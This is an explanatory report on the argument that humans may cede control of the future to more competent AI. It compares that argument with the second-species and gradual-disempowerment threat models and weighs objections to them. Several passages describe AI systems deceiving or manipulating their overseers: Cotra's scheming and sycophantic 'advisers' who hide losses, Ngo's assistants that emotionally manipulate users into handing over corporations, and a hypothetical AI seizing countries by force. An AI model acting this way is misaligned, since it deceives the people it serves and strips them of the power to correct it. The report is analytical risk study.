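# Loss of control via inferiority: the argument that humans will cede the future to more competent AI

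## What the argument says and whom it draws on

Loss of control via inferiority is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become so much better than humans at making decisions that people will hand most decisions over to them and so lose control of the future, probably with bad results for humanity. It is one of several arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this argument, people could give up control themselves through a long series of choices that each looked sensible, whereas the best-known arguments for existential risk from AI require a hostile machine or a seizure of power.

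In this report, delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Control of the future means humans' ability to steer what happens in the long run, including the ability to take back decisions they have delegated.

The name "loss of control via inferiority" comes from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a blog post by Katja Grace and Nathan Young for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI will develop and affect society. Grace is a researcher there, and Young writes about forecasting. The post briefly summarizes each argument and includes polls for readers. Loss of control via inferiority is third on the list, which ranges from AI agents with harmful goals to expert opinion.

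The authors warn that the ten arguments overlap. Several use different concepts to describe the same route to the same catastrophe, and they often do not rest on independent evidence, so a reader who finds each one slightly persuasive cannot simply add them up. For example, the fourth argument, loss of control via speed, is that events may come to move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices. A June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* presents one version of it as a form of the argument from AI superiority.

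### Four steps and a child king

In plain words, the published argument runs as follows:

1. AI will come to make decisions far better than humans do.
2. People will therefore probably give most decisions to AI.
3. Once AI makes most decisions, humans no longer control the future.
4. A future outside human control will probably go badly for humans.

Grace and Young illustrate this with a 1797 painting of the coronation of Henry VI, who became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. They point out that a child monarch has official power but can still find it hard to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent. Humans surrounded by advanced AI may be in a similar position.

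The picture of the child king shows that a ruler can lose control without being deposed, a point the four steps lack. A government or a company board could likewise keep its formal right to decide while AI systems framed the options and drafted the orders, and a count of human signatures would show no change. But a child king with devoted and capable advisers may do rather well. He suffers if they want something other than his good or misjudge what it is, and the four steps include no premise that AI would do either. Henry's minority also ended, whereas the gap in competence that Grace and Young describe has no set end.

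### Three wordings

AI Impacts worded the argument in three ways over two months. The first version was in the June draft of the list. The second was on a separate wiki page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, last edited on 9 August 2024, and the third was in the blog post published four days later.

| | Draft list, 18 June | Separate page, 9 August | Blog post, 13 August |
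|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Five | Five | Four |
| What AI is better at | Competence in general | Decision-making | Decision-making |
| What people hand over | Most decisions | Most decisions, "where competence matters" | Most decisions |
| Decisions AI takes unasked | Yes, by manipulating situations | Yes, by manipulating situations | No such step |
| A future without human control | High chance of being bad by human values | Will be bad by human values | Will probably be bad for humans |
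| Forms of superiority | Quality of thought, speed, number, ease of copying, coordination, transparency, no permanent death, others | Quality of thought, cheapness, speed | None listed |

The missing step makes the largest difference. In both earlier wordings, AI systems also take decisions that nobody gave them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations and work around the people who are supposed to be in charge of them. Without that step, AI systems take only the decisions that some person or institution lets them take. The argument is then about voluntary delegation, and its force depends on what people choose to hand over and whether they can reverse the choice. Nobody has to plan the combined result, since each firm or ministry may decide only about its own affairs. The post does not explain the cut, and the separate page still has all five steps, so the shorter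 version may be an abridgement rather than a change of mind.

The post's argument rests on AI systems making better decisions than people. An AI system could also outcompete people at making most decisions without deciding any of them better, if it were a thousand times cheaper or if its owner could run a million copies. Humans could then check any single decision, though not all of them. If the AI wins because it thinks better, checking is harder, because the person reviewing a decision may not be able to tell whether it is a good one. The argument's first step concerns only decision-making, so a machine that proves theorems or folds laundry better than any human does not by itself satisfy it.

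### Testing the steps

The first step is a prediction about AI, and forecasting offers a measured case of how near it is to coming true. Sound decisions depend on judging what will happen, and forecasts, unlike most decisions, receive a score. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular contests between professional human forecasters and AI "bots". As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explain, the spring contest set a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots on 99 shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organizers picked the bot team by its record on other questions, to keep the comparison fair. For a question that resolves "yes", the head-to-head score is

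100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to "yes" and *p* the probability that the professionals gave. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the professionals gave the true answer about 22% more probability than the bots did, in relative terms. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark against superforecasters, people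 with exceptional forecasting records.

Parity with the best humans falls short of the "much more competent" that the first step requires. But most decisions are made by people who aren't professional forecasters, and someone deciding whether to delegate compares the AI with herself or a colleague, so delegation can begin well before AI surpasses the experts. The bots already have an advantage in speed: in the spring contest they answered within an hour and a half, while the professionals had three days. But the forecasting questions resolve within months and have clear answers. Decisions that shape the long run don't provide such feedback, and they also involve choosing goals, which forecasting scores don't measure.

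The step from better decisions to delegated decisions rests on an unstated premise, that competence determines who decides, which is often false. Democracies do not give the vote only to the best informed, and parents keep decisions about their children that a specialist might make better. People keep decisions because they have a right to them, must answer for them, or just want to make them. The phrase "where competence matters" on the separate page allows for this, but it weakens the argument: if people keep the decisions about laws and who holds office, giving away the rest may not amount to ceding the future. Competition would strengthen the step, because if firms that delegate outdo firms that hesitate, the hesitant ones lose their market and their reluctance no longer affects the outcome. None of the four steps mentions competition, although Grace and Young treat it as a separate argument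 elsewhere in their list.

A second gap in the argument is that AI could make most decisions without having control. The separate page has a picture of a car, with the suggestion that human control of cars may soon become rare and a disadvantage, and that the pattern may spread to every use of human judgement. A driverless car makes thousands of decisions on a journey while the passenger chooses only the destination, yet few passengers would say that they had lost control of where they were going. The inference holds only if people also hand over the choice of destination or lose the ability to stop the car. Grace and Young give two counterarguments, one about software and one about companies, and both challenge this inference. A smaller problem is that the third step ends with humans losing control, while the fourth starts from humans having *no* control. A world in which people kept a veto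 over a few large questions would fall between the two.

The fourth step needs a reason why a future outside human control would be bad, and the word "competent" is ambiguous here. If it means that AI is better at getting people what they want, then delegation should improve the future by human standards, and the fourth step looks false. If it means that AI is better at pursuing whatever aim it happens to have, the step becomes plausible, but whether it holds depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what humans want. No step says that the AI has bad goals. By contrast, the first argument on the list, "competent non-aligned agents", includes the claim that humans will fail to give AI goals compatible with human welfare. The standard case, which Grace (2022) laid out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* in order to find holes in it, also opens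 with a premise about goals, that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Because this argument leaves goals out, a reader who doubts that machines will have any cannot dismiss it on that ground, but the omission also leaves the fourth step without support.

The fourth step may not be necessary under AI Impacts' own definition. The wiki version of the *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* covers any way in which AI might "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future", and the first three steps are enough to reach that outcome. The fourth has to show that people should mind losing that influence.

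The uncertainty also compounds, because the second and fourth steps each contain a "probably". If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of holding and the other two steps were certain, the whole argument would have a 49% chance of holding. The argument could therefore be more likely to fail than to hold and still describe a risk worth taking seriously.

### Christiano, Cotra and Ngo

Grace and Young say that three researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, have "favorably discussed" the argument. The wiki lists the same three as people who probably endorse it. In a footnote to the post, Young gives a personal estimate of 80% that each person endorsed the relevant argument at the time of the quotation, even if they thought another argument was stronger. On a separate page, AI Impacts describes the 80% as an average across the quotations and invites corrections.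 If the 80% holds for each of the three and the cases are independent, the chance that all three endorsed the argument is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The source that best fits the argument is Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He expected AI to accelerate economic growth, push human wages down and end the period in which human values alone steer society. The wiki quotes one sentence from his discussion of the third impact, which says that direct human control becomes harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and the design of new machines. Humans might try to make every goal-oriented decision themselves and use machines only as assistants. To show why this would be difficult, he imagined a minority of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then of 70 trillion. Even if all 7 billion people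 managed, each would be responsible for 1,000 workers in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If one person in ten managed, the figures would be 10,000 and 100,000. AI systems left to work on their own would outnumber and outperform those under close supervision.

This supplies the competitive pressure that the second step lacks, though as much through the number of AI workers as through the quality of their judgement. Christiano also offers a reason for the fourth step. He argued that most forces that shape the world, such as asteroids and the movement of tectonic plates, push it in no particular direction. Human preferences are the main exception, which made him optimistic that if humans survive, the world should end up roughly as they want it. Machines that pursued their own ends, perhaps ends someone had given them because those were easy to specify, would be a rival force. He doubted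 that people would do much to stop it, because he thought most do not care greatly whether the holders of resources share their long-term values. He also thought machines could make a plausible case for equal moral standing, which would leave a tolerant society reluctant to take resources back from them. That reluctance would make delegation harder to reverse.

He called this part of the essay more speculative than the rest and thought coordination, including regulation, was more likely to prevent this impact than to prevent the other two. He also acknowledged that machines might serve human interests or hold worthwhile values of their own, but he still guessed that the effect would be negative.

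Cotra was a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy when she gave the 2023 interview *Accidentally teaching AI to deceive us* on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She asked listeners to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply, but he can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which of them care about his interests and which only seem to.

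The story resembles that of Henry VI but makes a different point. Cotra offered it as an analogy for training AI systems that are more capable than their trainers, and she sorted the applicants by motive. A "Saint" wants what is good for the child, a "Sycophant" wants his approval, and a "Schemer" has plans of its own and wants access to the fortune. In a bad quarter the Saint reports the loss while the others cover it up, so the child may well reward the liars. He has to hire somebody, and all the harm comes from whom he hires. The story therefore illustrates the problem of alignment. It supports the inferiority argument indirectly, by showing how a gap in competence prevents the weaker party from checking whether the stronger one is on his side. Cotra suggested that trainers could address this by rewarding a system for proposals it can explain, instead of for apparent results, and by rewarding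 a second system for finding flaws in those proposals. She did not claim to know whether that would be enough.

The passage under Ngo's name comes from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), in a later version that AI Impacts dates to 2024. It concerns artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which match or exceed humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In one scenario, AGIs that work as personal assistants manipulate their users emotionally and feed them biased information. Users entrust them with ever more important decisions, including the design of more advanced AGIs, until the assistants effectively control large corporations. The users do delegate power, but because the assistants deceive them, and the scenario appears in a section on what *misaligned* AGIs could do. It fits the five-step wording, which includes a step about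 manipulation, far better than the post's four steps.

The same paper contains a closer match, in a passage that AI Impacts replaced with an ellipsis. It says companies and governments might "gradually cede control in the name of efficiency and competitiveness". In this scenario, rivalry between human institutions creates the pressure to delegate, and nobody is deceived. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann present it as a way for misaligned systems to gain power, so they assume the bad goals that Grace and Young's four steps leave out.

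## How it compares with the second-species argument and gradual disempowerment

Two other arguments also end with humans losing control. The second-species argument is that AI will dominate humans, as humans dominate other animals, because its abilities are superior. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that humans can lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces them, without a takeover. The inferiority argument does not explain why people would hand over the most important decisions, or why the result would be bad for them. Gradual disempowerment offers an answer to both problems, but the second-species argument helps little with either.

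### The analogy with animals

AI Impacts sets out the second-species argument in four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

People usually illustrate the second-species argument with gorillas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humans' fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. In The Week's *AI*,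 Russell asked, "How do you maintain power over entities more powerful than you forever?"

AI Impacts also lists Richard Ngo and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among those who probably endorse the argument. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo says that humans might become only the second most powerful species if the AI systems do not want to obey them, a condition that the four steps omit. This condition matters because gorillas lose their forests to people who want timber and farmland, while a more able species that wanted nothing from gorillas, or wanted them to flourish, might do them no harm.

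The second-species argument and the inferiority argument both start from AI's superior ability. The second-species argument infers from what happened to other animals, such as gorillas, that AI will dominate, but it doesn't describe how AI would take charge. Gorillas did not hand decisions over to humans. The inferiority argument relies on a specific mechanism, delegation, which people can observe by checking who makes lending or hiring decisions today and whether anyone can reverse them. It is also easier to defeat, because it fails if people refuse to delegate important decisions, whereas the second-species argument would still cover an AI that took power against their wishes.

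Another weakness of the analogy is that other apes had no part in making humans, whereas people design and train AI systems and can select for obedience. AI Impacts touches on this when it asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Dogs might be a better comparison than gorillas, since people bred them to be docile. But the breeders were always more intelligent than the dogs, and people who train a system more capable than themselves may misjudge what they have selected for.

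### Three counterarguments

AI Impacts lists three objections to the second-species argument. One is that humans may owe their dominance more to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and store knowledge, than to individual intelligence. A person who grew up alone in a forest would be no match for a gorilla. If human dominance does come mainly from culture, a machine that thinks better than any one person has not yet surpassed humanity as a whole. The objection also has some force against the inferiority argument, because an AI decision-maker often has to outperform a whole ministry or company, with its records and procedures, rather than one official. But culture may not remain a human advantage, because AI systems learn from the written record of human culture and developers can copy what one system has learned to millions of others.

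Intelligence also doesn't seem to bring dominance among animals in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. This hardly affects the inferiority argument, because that argument is about what happens when a less able party delegates decisions to a more able one, and beetles have never delegated any to elephants.

The remaining objection is that powerful states arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. This has some weight against predictions of extinction, although it leaves out peoples who lost most of their land and population and never regained a state. But colonized peoples did lose control of their future, often for generations, which is what the inferiority argument predicts. Their later independence suggests that such a loss can be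 temporary. Colonial powers, however, relied on local workers, soldiers and clerks, who could strike, mutiny or stop cooperating. An AI-run economy might not need human cooperation, a possibility central to gradual disempowerment.

### Six claims about institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even an incremental increase in AI capabilities, with no coordinated attempt to seize power, poses a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment. They released the full paper in January 2025 and published a version of it, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year. In plain words, they make six claims:

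1. Governments, markets and other large institutions broadly serve human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
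4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and states depend on one another, so a loss of human influence in one can deepen the losses in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to sustain themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

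Implicit influence is the most original part of the thesis. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. An employer must offer terms that people will accept, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. People seldom notice this kind of influence, because no large society has ever run without human work.

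The gradual disempowerment argument gives the last step of the inferiority argument the support it lacks, without assuming that AI has bad goals. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions have served people largely because they needed people, and that need disappears once AI does the work. Each AI system could follow its owner's instructions faithfully while the institutions around it gradually became less responsive to everyone else. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise treats the danger as one that could remain even if efforts to prevent AI systems from seeking power succeed.

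Oil states are a partial precedent. A government with large oil revenues depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. States also need little work from retired people, yet spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. Explicit influence can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least where most younger adults work and expect to retire. Nobody knows whether it would protect a whole population in that position.

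The thesis also bears on whether humans would lose control if AI made most decisions. Voters could stay in control by setting the direction while AI handled the details, like passengers in a driverless car, only if officials carried out the results of their votes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials have less reason to do so when the state can get its revenue, administration and security without the voters. People could then be unable to make anyone comply, even if they kept the formal right to take decisions back.

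People can also lose influence without delegating anything. A translator whose clients switch to AI loses income and bargaining power, even though she has handed over no decisions. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI alternatives to humans in almost every role, including worker, decision-maker, artist and companion. Their thesis is therefore broader than the inferiority argument, and it can hold even where AI is cheaper than a person but no better at the task.

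*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that the gradual disempowerment framework depends on institutions being aligned enough today for corrective feedback to work. If the framework misjudges that alignment, the essay argues, everything built on it would need to be reconsidered, including the proposed remedies. If institutions already serve people badly, AI has less good alignment to destroy, but there would also be more harmful incentives for it to follow and weaker means of correcting course.

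### Two firms and a human signature

Kulveit and colleagues also include competition, which the inferiority argument's delegation step leaves out. They argue that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will eventually displace those who resist. For example, a firm that keeps people involved in its decisions has to pay them and wait for their answers, while rivals that have replaced them with AI don't.

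An invented example shows how this could work. Two firms start at the same size. One requires a person to sign off on every important decision and grows by 5% a year. The other lets AI decide and grows by 10%. After *t* years, the slower firm's share of their combined size is

1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.05)^*t*).

The slower firm, which keeps human sign-off, has about 28% of the business after 20 years and about 9% after 50. By then most decisions have moved to AI, even though half of the original firms never delegated theirs.

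The result depends on the gap in growth rates. If the faster firm grew by only 6% a year, the slower one would still have about 38% of the combined size after 50 years. The example also assumes that human sign-off brings the firm no benefit. If reviewers caught expensive mistakes, or if customers and insurers insisted on a human signature, the gap could shrink or reverse. A law that required sign-off at both firms could close the gap, provided competitors abroad faced the same rule.

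The same figures help explain Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their influence but may remain comfortable or even grow richer, like the slower firm, which is more than eleven times its original size after 50 years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to "cattle in an industrial farm".

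A relative loss can become an absolute one when supply is fixed. Suppose the two firms spend the same proportion of their wealth on land, and the amount of land is fixed. The slower firm can afford half of the land at the start but only 9% after 50 years, despite growing elevenfold. People need land, energy and water to live, so rising incomes would not necessarily protect them if much richer AI-run competitors wanted the same resources.

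### How the losses reinforce one another

In the economy, AI takes over jobs and then decision-making roles. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to, and some of that material may exploit human weaknesses. The state could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation.

Humans might be able to reverse each of these losses if they still controlled the other two areas. For example, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that friendlier policy would make them richer. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI could give it more influence over their beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise.

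EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that the researchers use the tobacco industry as an analogy, because its economic power gave it influence over politics and culture. The analogy can also support a more hopeful view, since many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places against the industry's wishes. But this took decades, and those governments still depended on the work and taxes of the people whom smoking harmed.

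### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks such scenarios leave out much of what people would do. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He finds that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that slows it. In his view, society in both accounts slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers unlikely given the historical record.

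His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when people destroyed threshing machines. He also points to recent hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and strikes in the creative industries over rules for its use. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also draws on reactance, the psychological tendency of people to try to win back a freedom they value when they feel it is being taken away.

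He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy. A worldwide, permanent loss of human influence would have to overcome all these differences. However, a country that restricts AI may be in the same position as the slower firm in the two-firm example. It has defences that a firm lacks, such as tariffs and treaties, but its relative power could still decline.

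Jedlička's criticism fairly describes how Kulveit and colleagues expect events to unfold, though they do propose countermeasures. EconoTimes lists several, including human oversight requirements, limits on AI autonomy in selected areas and taxes on AI revenue. They accept that companies might evade such measures and that the measures may work less well without international coordination. They also argue that people might notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one system weakens the defences in the others.

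Which view is right may depend on when people resist. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and screenwriters could bargain over AI in 2023 because studios still needed them to write. If implicit influence matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues believe, resistance will be most effective early, while AI still depends on human work, and will weaken as AI replaces people. Early, well-organised resistance could therefore prove Jedlička right, but late resistance might fail even if it were widespread. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

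Jedlička also predicts that, on the other side, people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends further expansion. That would be the kind of reinforcing feedback that he criticises the gradual scenarios for relying on, so including social conflict in the scenario does not by itself make disempowerment less likely.

### Urgency, speed and consent

Some researchers say the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one calls it "a civilization-scale problem", according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, from October 2026. Their urgency is based more on the theory than on measurement. The 2025 paper describes a scenario but gives no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes points out, and 80,000 Hours notes disagreement about how serious the problem is.

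Evidence from workplaces covers only the beginning of the process. According to EconoTimes, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies and reported in April 2026 that workers were spending more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. It found no consistent change in the skills they needed. AI had changed the workers' tasks without replacing the workers, which is equally consistent with the early stage of gradual disempowerment and with lasting human supervision.

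In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes people voluntarily giving AI more and more power, and doubts that humanity would survive the result for long. Mowshowitz stresses that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might last just a few years. If so, people would have little time to organise resistance.

The word "voluntarily" also needs qualifying. A company's directors may choose to delegate decisions to AI while its employees and the public have no say, and a competitor may follow only because it would otherwise go out of business. The inferiority argument treats the people handing over decisions as if they were a single group, but in gradual disempowerment a few people can make the choice while many others bear the loss.

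| | Second-species argument | Loss of control via inferiority | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the loss? | Superior abilities, by analogy with animals | Delegation to better decision-makers | Competition, and institutions that no longer need people |
| Does AI need goals of its own? | The four steps do not mention them, but harmful dominance seems to require them | No | No |
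| Do humans consent? | No | Yes, one decision at a time | Some do, often under pressure; others have no say |
| How fast does it happen? | Not specified | Not specified; depends on how fast people delegate | Step by step, possibly within a few years |

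## Can people delegate decisions and stay in control?

People often delegate decisions without losing control, because they can replace whoever decides for them. A patient who leaves the dose to a pharmacist can change pharmacists, and voters who leave the details of the budget to a finance ministry can change the government. The inferiority argument works only if there is a reason why handing most decisions to AI would be different, and its critics doubt that there is one.

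### Software that outperforms its users

In the only objection on the AI Impacts wiki page about the argument, Grace and Young say that people generally don't seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. Experience supports this. Computers have played chess better than any human for many years, yet people still run the tournaments and decide whether computers may take part. Other programs route phone calls or adjust the fuel mixture in an engine far faster than people could. If making better decisions were enough to gain control, some of this software should have gained it by now.

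But each of these programs does a narrow task, and people choose the aim and can usually judge the result. An AI that was better than people at making decisions in general would also be better at choosing aims and judging results, and people might hand over those jobs for the same reason they handed over the narrow tasks.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. In their view, delegation becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose those means. They therefore distinguish the influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, from *Q*, the probability that people will keep meaningful influence or eventually regain it, given some hazardous process driven by AI. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*.

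A country could do badly on one measure and well on the other. Suppose AI ran its power grid and tax system, but the country kept trained engineers, rival suppliers and a legislature that could order a switch. People would make few of the decisions, yet *Q* could be high. If the engineers who understood the grid retired and nobody replaced them, *Q* would fall even though the AI made no more decisions than before. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers on either quantity.

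The history of software is weak evidence of how high *Q* would be with more capable AI, because when a program failed, the engineers, judges and legislators who could correct or ban it were human. If AI did much of their work too, people would depend on AI to take decisions back from AI.

### Companies that compete for customers

Grace and Young's other objection is that companies are more competent than individuals but don't overpower them. An airline knows far more about aircraft than its passengers do, and a bank has better lawyers than most of its borrowers. People protect themselves by comparing reputations, switching to competitors and relying on regulators. They could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users. Grace and Young think this might substantially reduce untrustworthy behaviour. AI could make it easier to judge which systems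 to trust, since a user can ask one company's system to check another's advice.

Christiano had considered companies ten years earlier, and his explanation of why people can control them casts doubt on the comparison. He wrote that it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, if PepsiCo came to control 30% of resources and used them for a corporate mission of no interest to humans. He thought PepsiCo was still "at the mercy of human interests" because it consists of people working together, under a legal duty to act in the interest of other people. Automation could remove those people, and a firm that managed itself might pursue profit as an end. That can be useful to society, but Christiano thought humans would see no value in the end itself. Society might require such a firm to seek profit only where that served people, but he thought this sounded complicated and made no confident prediction.

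Employees are a check on a company because they can refuse orders or report them. A company that wants to dump waste illegally needs somebody to drive the lorry and somebody to falsify the records. If AI replaced those employees, the law could still restrain the company, but only if inspectors and courts could tell when the company had broken it.

Competition also has limits. It rewards what users notice, and it is easier to judge whether a parcel arrived than whether marriage advice was good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It flagged conversations that could moderately or severely distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. A company that competes for approval could therefore have a reason to supply more of them. Competition also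 protects only the customer. When an employer uses AI to sort job applications, the applicants cannot switch to a different system.

### If the AI is aligned

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, challenges the assumption that handing over decisions is bad. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that aligned AI could do better on all three counts. It says keeping control from such AI could be "a grave mistake", much like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison resembles Grace and Young's child king, but emphasises how badly a child might rule.

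If control includes the ability to take decisions back, delegating to an aligned AI might not be a loss of control, since the AI would return a decision when people wanted it back. But people would first have to tell whether the AI was aligned, which is the problem Cotra's eight-year-old faces.

The author sees greater danger in misaligned AI and in a few people gaining extreme power. Most people would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. The leading states and AI companies have only dozens of people at the top. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants whether they were about to lose power, and then agree on how to prevent it. After a couple of days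 with the paper, the author guesses that scenarios in which *all* humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied in the comments on the notes that much depends on what "aligned" means. In his view, gradual disempowerment could still happen if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of, and resolved conflicts between their wishes without egregious mistakes. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, like carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The notes' author disagreed, answering that even the modest kind of alignment would make power-seeking AI a much bigger worry than gradual disempowerment.

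Kulveit also doubted that the people formally in charge would keep real power. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. Today, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say in how the state spends them. Kulveit expected government AI to serve the interests of institutions, so officials might approve whatever it proposes. If it obeyed one person instead, such as a president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship.

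Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the history of the monarchy. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. By analogy, AI might seize some countries by force and the rest might then surrender, which is closer to the familiar story of an AI takeover than to a quiet loss of influence.

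Money from assets may protect people less than it appears to. Kulveit pointed out that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and the author replied that this is already true today. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to fall back on. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone who lived on investments or state payments would be in the pensioner's position.

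The notes also include an attempt at the strongest case for the opposing view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people can keep up only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to worthless ends of their own. The systems don't seek power, but most people prefer AI that plays down the loss, and rival countries can't verify each other's promises to stop. The author found this case more convincing than expected but still thought such a large change unlikely.

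Even if a few people ended up with power, the inferiority argument would still hold for everyone else. It might matter little to them whether AI or a small group ruled, although a small group would at least have human values and might share its wealth.

### Work that would still be left

A further objection comes from economics. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it could still make sense for people to do some of the work. Economists call the reason comparative advantage: what matters is how much of one thing a worker gives up to produce another. Here is an invented example:

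| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an AI system is better than a person at both teaching and writing reports. Each has ten hours, and a school needs ten lessons. If the AI teaches, the lessons take it one hour. The AI then writes 900 reports and the person writes 20 over the ten hours, for a total of 920. If the person teaches, the lessons take all ten hours, and the AI writes 1,000 reports. Having the person teach therefore produces 80 more reports, even though the AI is the better teacher.

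The result holds only if AI time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI system costs $50 an hour and can teach ten lessons in that time, each lesson costs $5, so a person who teaches one equally good lesson an hour can't charge more than $5. If the system's cost falls to $1 an hour, the most she can charge is 10 cents.

People may also pay extra for a human. Chess is very popular even though computers play it better, because spectators like to see what a person can do, and a dying person may want company from somebody who can feel for them. These preferences could weaken if machines became much better or people got used to them. Moral beliefs may last longer. Many people think only a human should sentence another human to prison. Those who think so because human judges make fewer mistakes would have to change their minds if AI made fewer still, but those who think an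 offender is owed judgement by a fellow human would not.

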